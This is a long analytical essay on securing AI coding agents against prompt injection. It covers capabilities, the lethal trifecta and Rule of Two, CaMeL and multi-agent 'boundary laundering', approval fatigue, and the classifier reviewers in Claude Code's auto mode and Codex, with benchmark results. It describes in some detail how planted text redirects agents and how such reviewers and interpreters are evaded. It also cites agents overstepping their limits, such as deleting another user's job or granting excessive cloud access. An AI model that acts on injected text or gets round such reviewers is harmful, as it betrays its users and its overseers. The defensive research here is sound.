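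Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants access to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one on, and typing the file's name doesn't grant access to it. Unix-like operating systems have something similar in file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explains that a process can't get access to a new file by guessing a number, but has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process.

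A coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the engineer's GitHub token and reads text from strangers. When it pushes a branch, GitHub can verify the token but not whether the engineer or a stranger's text prompted the push. A token limited to one repository is closer to a capability than one that covers the engineer's whole account, and a proxy that accepts pushes to only one branch is closer still. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that goes further by issuing capabilities for a single subtask and revoking them when the subtask ends.

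Capabilities alone protect an agent less well than they protected the compiler, because the compiler's code fixed what it would do with each file. If a language model can read private code and post public comments, a stranger's text might lead it to post the private code publicly. Designers therefore also have to control which text can influence the use of each capability.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

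In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into finding the private data and sending it off. Almost any network access can be used to send data out, including loading an image or showing the user a link to click. One of Willison's examples is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. He advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely.

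The agent on the engineer's laptop has all three: it reads private code, it reads bug comments and package documentation, and it can reach the internet. It needs the private code to fix it, and it may need the documentation, so the easiest thing to remove is its ability to send data out. If the agent's commands can reach only one branch of the private repository, everyone who sees the result already has access to the code. Allowing a pull request to a public repository would let the agent expose private code again.

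The trifecta is about theft, but a deceived agent that can't send anything to outsiders could still overwrite a colleague's branch. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers this kind of harm. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Meta says an agent should have at most two of these in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

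| Property removed | How the repository task changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads only code and comments by the company's employees | An outsider's text may already be in an installed package |
| Sensitive systems and private data | The agent works on a stand-in project without real code or keys | The real test probably stays broken |
| Changing state and communicating | The agent prepares a fix in a sandbox, and the engineer checks and pushes it | The engineer may approve a bad fix |

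In Meta's example, an internal coding agent avoids untrustworthy inputs by filtering material according to who wrote it. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It could read package documentation on the web, then permanently lose network access before it opens the private code. The web text is still in its prompt, so someone has to check the fix before it leaves the sandbox.

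Meta offers hypothetical examples and no measurements, and it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule seems most useful while a team can still redesign its product. However, it does not distinguish an agent that can push to one branch from one that can email anybody. A more precise defence has to track individual pieces of data.

### How CaMeL works

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, so the privileged model can have the software display a summary, for instance, without reading it.

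Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this pattern and in March 2025 published a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through their main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's email address. CaMeL handles the request like this:

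1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable.
3. When the program needs the name and the address, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the two values in a fixed format.
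4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted if the notes do.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that run at the moment of the call.

If an attacker edits the notes so that the quarantined model returns a stranger's address, a system with two models and no tags runs the plan as written and sends the document to the stranger. In CaMeL, the policy for sending email can require a trusted recipient. The interpreter detects that the address came from the notes and isn't among the user's known contacts, so it stops and prompts the user.

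CaMeL calls its tags capabilities. They differ from Hardy's, because they describe data and don't themselves open anything. The general technique is information-flow tracking, which goes back to the 1970s. Kolluri and colleagues set out the rules for agents. If a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read *z*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

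If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. An agent may then send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* if every recipient is a permitted reader:

*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

Under a separate rule, the agent may take an action with serious consequences, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision.

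These rules would keep Bob's document from the stranger, but Bob could still get the wrong file. If the planted text changes the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the recipient check still passes.

The separation also improves privacy. The company that runs the planning model never sees the user's documents, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

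### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. Kolluri and colleagues say designs like CaMeL reduce task completion on this benchmark by up to 30%. Later tests by other groups found larger reductions.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports testing CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on each banking task three times. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off. Both groups were promoting their own systems and may not have set CaMeL up as well as its designers would, but they separately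 found that it completed well under half the work with its policies on.

Garby and colleagues also examined where the protection comes from by sorting 144 pairs, each combining a banking task with an attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool that never appears in the plan, and separating the plan from the data is generally enough to stop it. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan has no payment step, and no text in a transaction can add one. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, so the policies matter.

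Even there, CaMeL without policies resisted 138 of 141 attack runs with one of the models. The policies therefore stopped only a few more attacks on AgentDojo, and they roughly halved the number of completed tasks. But the benchmark understates their value because its attacks are fixed in advance. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to corrupt the data in the steps already planned instead of adding steps, and only the policies defend against that.

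*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because it writes whole programs where other agents just pick a tool.

### When one agent instructs another

In many products, one agent now delegates parts of a task to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even when every agent uses it. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent's planner never saw the database text, but the summary became part of the instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted. An attacker's sentence in the database therefore made the messaging agent also send the applicants' data to an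 outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of the same problem in software development, in which one agent summarizes and stores a malicious comment on a pull request, and another agent later acts on it when deploying the software.

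The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read, and the tags travel with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues converted AgentDojo into a benchmark for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. These are the shares that succeeded:

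| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

All of these runs had the policies turned off, so they test only the separation of plans from data. Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents involved boundary laundering.

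GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need one. The benchmark's attacks may be too weak. In a large public competition, people adapted their attacks to the models and found some that worked against every frontier model included.

Stronger models also lose less with the defence. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. However, this test left out the policies, which caused much of the loss in the banking tests. One member of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

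### Counting approvals as a cost

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these systems. A typical agent without information-flow tracking asks for approval before each consequential action, yet benchmarks count its tasks as completed as if the approvals were free. Kolluri and colleagues instead measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent can finish with no approvals at all while following the security policies. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, by now an old model:

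| Agent | Tasks finished with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before each consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels on its data | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that also hides untrusted text in variables | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, built on FIDES | 59.1% |

By this measure, restricting the flow of data makes an agent more autonomous, because it has to ask only when the labels can't show that an action is safe.

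Prudentia does better than FIDES partly because its planner has access to the policies and can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, this reduced the number of approvals across the benchmark from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, though the share of tasks completed with approvals also fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%.

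On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The same attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers wrote.

Endorsement carries its own risk because a user who endorses a malicious email approves every instruction in it. A careless endorsement can therefore do more damage than carelessly approving a single action.

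### Someone has to write the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because people have to write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system and is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. *SPA* (2026) similarly notes that systems with detailed rules for each tool are only as secure as those rules are correct and complete.

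There is some evidence that people write such rules badly. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that 69% to 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A well-made allowlist should do better because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, prohibitions are the weaker kind of rule. But Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed an honest policy author and that none addressed mistakes in the policies.

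In the repository example, GitHub already records who may read the code, so those labels take almost no extra work. Trust is harder to label, because someone has to decide whether a colleague's comment counts as trusted if it quotes a customer's bug report, and whether a package becomes trusted once the company has used it for a year. An attacker can get in if the policy counts too much as trusted, but a policy that is too strict sends the engineer a stream of requests to approve.

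### Open-ended tasks resist advance planning

Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to the fact that CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and add a step if it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths its planner anticipated. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the agent that had requested the data carried on without detecting the mismatch.

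These limits are deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose patterns are meant to stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". That may be a small loss for an assistant that books travel but a larger one for an agent that debugs code, because debugging is much closer to an arbitrary task.

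A CaMeL-style plan for the failing test is still possible. The program could run the test, give the error and the relevant files to the quarantined model, write the suggested fix to disk, and repeat this up to ten times before opening a pull request. That might work for a simple bug, but if the cause was a server setting that the plan didn't cover, the program would use up its ten attempts and stop.

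Running the test also executes the fix. The quarantined model has no tools, but the code it wrote runs with whatever access the test has, and the interpreter can't track data inside a running program. A coding agent of this kind therefore still needs an operating-system sandbox around its commands.

FIDES is more flexible. Its planner can read untrusted text when it has to, but after that the system treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and restricts its actions. In the repository task, the agent could read the error and work freely in the sandbox, but would need approval to push. This seems to suit programming better than a fixed plan, and it is close to what Meta recommends.

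### False text can still mislead

None of these designs checks whether the text an agent reads is true. Meta says its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer. In CaMeL, a planted sentence can't add a step to the plan, but it can affect which of the planned branches the program takes and change the summary that the user reads and acts on.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose tracking is always on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The attack works because the user did tell the agent to make whatever payment the file described. An agent could refuse to act on the contents of any file, but then it couldn't pay a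 genuine bill from a file either. CaMeL's designers found the same kind of failure in their own tests and put it outside what CaMeL defends against.

The failing test has a similar weakness. Someone could write in the bug report that the test is out of date and that the right fix is to remove the check it covers. If the quarantined model accepts this, the agent removes a security check without violating any policy, because it opens an ordinary pull request on the permitted branch and uses only permitted data. A reviewer would need to know what the check was for to catch the problem.

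### Where the trust goes

A system like CaMeL has to trust its planner, although it needs almost no trust in the quarantined model to prevent unauthorized actions. Kolluri and colleagues state that their system, like CaMeL and FIDES, assumes a trusted user, planner and tools. Instructions that the user pastes in by mistake and malicious tool descriptions are outside its scope.

The Anthropic exercise in which an employee started Claude Code with a malicious prompt falls into this gap, because the planner would have received that prompt as the user's request. Labels could still have helped. Garby and colleagues prove that, unless a plan endorses untrusted data, even a completely compromised planner can do only what the checks in the tools allow. A rule that cloud credentials may go only to the cloud provider would therefore have stopped the leak, but only if Claude had to read the credentials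 through tools that label them. Ordinary shell commands don't label the data they read.

Safety then depends on the interpreter's checks being right, which makes the interpreter a trusted component. Garby and colleagues found two flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. First, it marks a value as secret when the program changes it in response to a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged, which can also reveal the secret. Second, when a policy stops a program, an ordinary loop that the interpreter doesn't track can start another attempt, and repeated refusals gradually leak information. Multi-CaMeL inherits the first flaw, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge, but avoids the second because it doesn't retry.

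Garby and colleagues responded by writing their interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs, and proving that it tracks information correctly. This improves on testing because the proof covers every program the interpreter can run, including those a model writes. A developer still has to label the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool, and the proof doesn't fully model outside services.

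The interpreter depends on its compiler and operating system, and on the hypervisor if the agent's commands run in a virtual machine. Any of these could also be wrong. Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the programs it builds, including new versions of itself. Reading all the source code doesn't reveal the back door, because it exists only in the compiled programs. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code can't by itself justify trust in software that other people built.

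Like a sandbox, this design shifts trust from the model to other parts of the system, here the interpreter, the people who write the policies and the underlying software. That is a large gain in many cases, because an interpreter applies the same rule every time, however persuasive the text. The gain is smallest where the policy has to express a judgement, such as whether a security check in the code is still needed.

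## The case for reviewing each action

Many of the judgements a fixed policy can't make are about what the user wanted. Suppose the agent in the repository example is about to overwrite its branch on GitHub. That is the right thing to do if the engineer has asked it to throw away the first attempt and start again, but if a colleague has added work to the branch in the meantime, overwriting it destroys that work. The token and the branch are the same in both cases, so a limit on access has to allow both or neither. A reviewer who knows what the engineer asked for can tell them apart.

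Anthropic gives two examples from its own incidents. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, although it might have been someone else's. In the other, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Access limits are poorly suited to preventing such mistakes, because people who run jobs and manage accounts need to be able to delete jobs and grant access.

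Software practitioners seem to reason in the same way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about an agent's requests depended on the action's risk and scope, but also on whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend that tools distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user intended.

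Sandboxes also require decisions, such as whether to let the agent download a missing package. The agent can't finish its task if the sandbox blocks every such request, but a sandbox that allows them all provides little protection.

### How people answer approval prompts

The obvious reviewer is the user. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposes.

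A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is unsafe.

Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is almost as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

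Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, so general carelessness doesn't explain the habit. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices gave such approvals more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results suggest that warning people about the danger is not enough.

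*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched approvals off or otherwise let everything through. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

More prompts can also make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that prompts the reviewer five times with one that prompts for every action. After 300 harmless requests, a tired reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one, so the stricter guard can be less safe. Salerno and colleagues argue that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference when they may only reflect fatigue.

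Asking people to set permissions in advance doesn't obviously help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the request. One group reviewed each action, and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133.

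In Yan's experiment, the people who judged each action also did about six points better than the model. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and the prompts described each action in plain language, so their job was easier than that of a developer who has to approve hundreds of shell commands.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives the job of approving actions to a classifier. Claude Code first sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

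1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because the classifier would never see the commands most able to do damage.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, since the user can check and reverse them through version control.
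3. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the use of outside tools.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If its answer is no, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the reasoning, which takes more time and compute, is rarely necessary.

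The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in and has more than twenty blocking rules. Users can add their own trusted services and exceptions.

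In the repository task, the agent can read the code and edit the test without review. The command to run the test goes to the classifier, which should allow it. Pushing to the working branch is one of the standard exceptions. If the push fails and the agent starts searching the disk for another token, the classifier should block the search.

Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. For example, an agent that is about to delete something might write, deliberately or by mistake, that the user had implicitly agreed. The classifier also doesn't see tool outputs, which is where an attacker's text usually arrives. If a file contains instructions for the agent to send its passwords to a website, the classifier can judge the attempt to send them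 without reading the file.

Anthropic tried other combinations. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and outputs. When shown only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. But under the chosen design, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

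A separate check scans tool outputs for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the output. When an agent delegates work to another, the classifier reviews the instruction before the second agent receives it, then reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results.

When an action is refused, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it stops the process.

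Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. It now checks whether a push would go to a public or private repository, and whether there is unsaved work before a command that could discard it. It should also never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation from November 2026, auto mode is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

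### The first results

In March 2026 Anthropic published tests of each stage on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | Leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable but less safe. In a task with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 17 of them, while both stages together would block fewer than one on average. But adding the second stage also more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

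The 17% is also a rough figure, because it represents only about nine misses. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The main reason to have a reviewer is to judge what the user wanted, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger and wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

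*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness directly with 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. An agent that couldn't use the proper command often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The result shows how much the classifier depends on users saying exactly what they mean, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's because, as Ji and colleagues point out, the requests are unlike ordinary traffic.

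### When the command hides the harm

A reviewer can also understand the user perfectly and still not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command removes only the build files in one project but removes the source code and the repository's history in another.

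A system called Caper runs each command before anyone approves it. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network off, and gives a model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read any passwords. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

To test this, Wu, Chen and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a harmless one that looks the same from outside. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this to 62.7%, and replacing its classifier with Caper reduced it to 6.9%. On a second benchmark with a wider range of harms, the same replacement reduced the rate from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither the agent nor the reviewing model came from Anthropic, so the figures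 compare methods but don't measure the error rate of auto mode as Anthropic runs it.

A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% with the report. Approval took about three seconds either way.

This kind of review needs a sandbox that prevents the trial run from affecting anything outside the machine. A malicious program might also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until later, which neither benchmark tested.

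### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands:

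| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. A system that stopped whenever either one flagged a command would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding the human check to the classifier therefore catches only six more commands, about half a percentage point, but interrupts everyone throughout the session.

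The commands that fooled the classifier tended to fool people as well, which weakens the case for interrupting people to review commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if they and the classifier had made their mistakes independently.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

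Anthropic paid for the study and wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and an engineer whose own files are at stake might look more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Data from a browser game suggest that inattention explains much of the low figure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions by players, who approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. The players knew that they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were dangerous. They missed one threat in three, while the testers missed more than five in six. The commands were different, so the comparison is rough, but people can apparently recognize many dangerous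 commands when they are looking for them.

Even so, only 20.8% of the players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Nearly half blocked a safe command to clear out old build files. And 64.7% approved the most-missed threat, a script with a harmless-sounding name, although its contents appeared in the log just above the prompt.

Anthropic also has evidence from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

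Together, the results make a good case that auto mode is safer than the way most people answer prompts, but they don't show that it is safer than careful review by a person. In March Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why the published miss rates differ

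Anthropic's best-known miss rates for auto mode are 17% from March 2026 and 11% and 7% from August. They look like steady progress, but each comes from a different set of cases:

| Miss rate | The cases | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later |
| 11% | Clearly dangerous commands | The prompts in the study of 1,053 testers |
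| 7% | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, a British AI safety company |

The 52 overeager actions are hard to judge because the agent was trying to help and each step was related to the request, so the classifier had to decide whether the request covered it. The commands in the tester study were meant to be obviously dangerous, so consent mattered less. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, which should make them harder to judge than ordinary traffic. But Anthropic saw some of them before the final test and strengthened the classifier against them.

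Only Apollo's test compares two versions of the classifier on the same kind of attack. The newer version missed 7% of all the attacks in the test, down from 12% for the older one. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the newer version caught about half of those the older one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the older one had caught. The classifier improved, but by less than the drop from 17% to 7% suggests.

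The chance that a dangerous action gets through in an engineer's own work depends on how often the agent attempts each kind of action and how clearly the engineer writes requests, so none of these figures measures it.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Its scope is narrower than auto mode's, because Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

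| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs |
| When refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

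*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how auto-review works inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and run without review. Auto-review approves 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times.

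OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. According to *Auto-review*, in OpenAI's Codex documentation, OpenAI's reviewer can read tool outputs and occasionally look up missing context, though it doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and messages in which the agent argues for its actions. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same model, so it is hard to say which is better.

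In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that delete or tamper with data, the catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%. They say that Auto-review missed these attacks mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The approval rate is an imperfect measure of false alarms because it treats users' decisions as correct. Some of the 0.9% of requests that Auto-review refused may have been dangerous ones that tired users had approved.

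Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also say the reviewer isn't meant to stop a model that is scheming against its users, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

### A test of planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. The company wrote 72 scenarios in which planted text tries to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud, and ran each ten times. Anthropic published the share of attacks that succeeded:

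| | With the reviewer on | With all checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% (none of 720) | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The comparison favours Claude but provides little evidence about auto mode. Almost no attacks worked on the Claude models even with the checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The difference between the products comes mainly from the models. Auto-review faced many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it prevented about two thirds of them.

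Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. That should have helped the attackers more against Claude than against GPT-5.6, which makes Claude's result more impressive. But the comparison left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

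The test also used attacks chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode which he says works 80% of the time. Willison also reported that in a few runs the classifier blocked Claude's own attempt to stop the malicious program.

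### A boundary or a layer

On the day of the launch, Willison wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI" because their results are not deterministic. An attack that fails today may succeed tomorrow with slightly different wording. He wants a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed rules that don't depend on the model.

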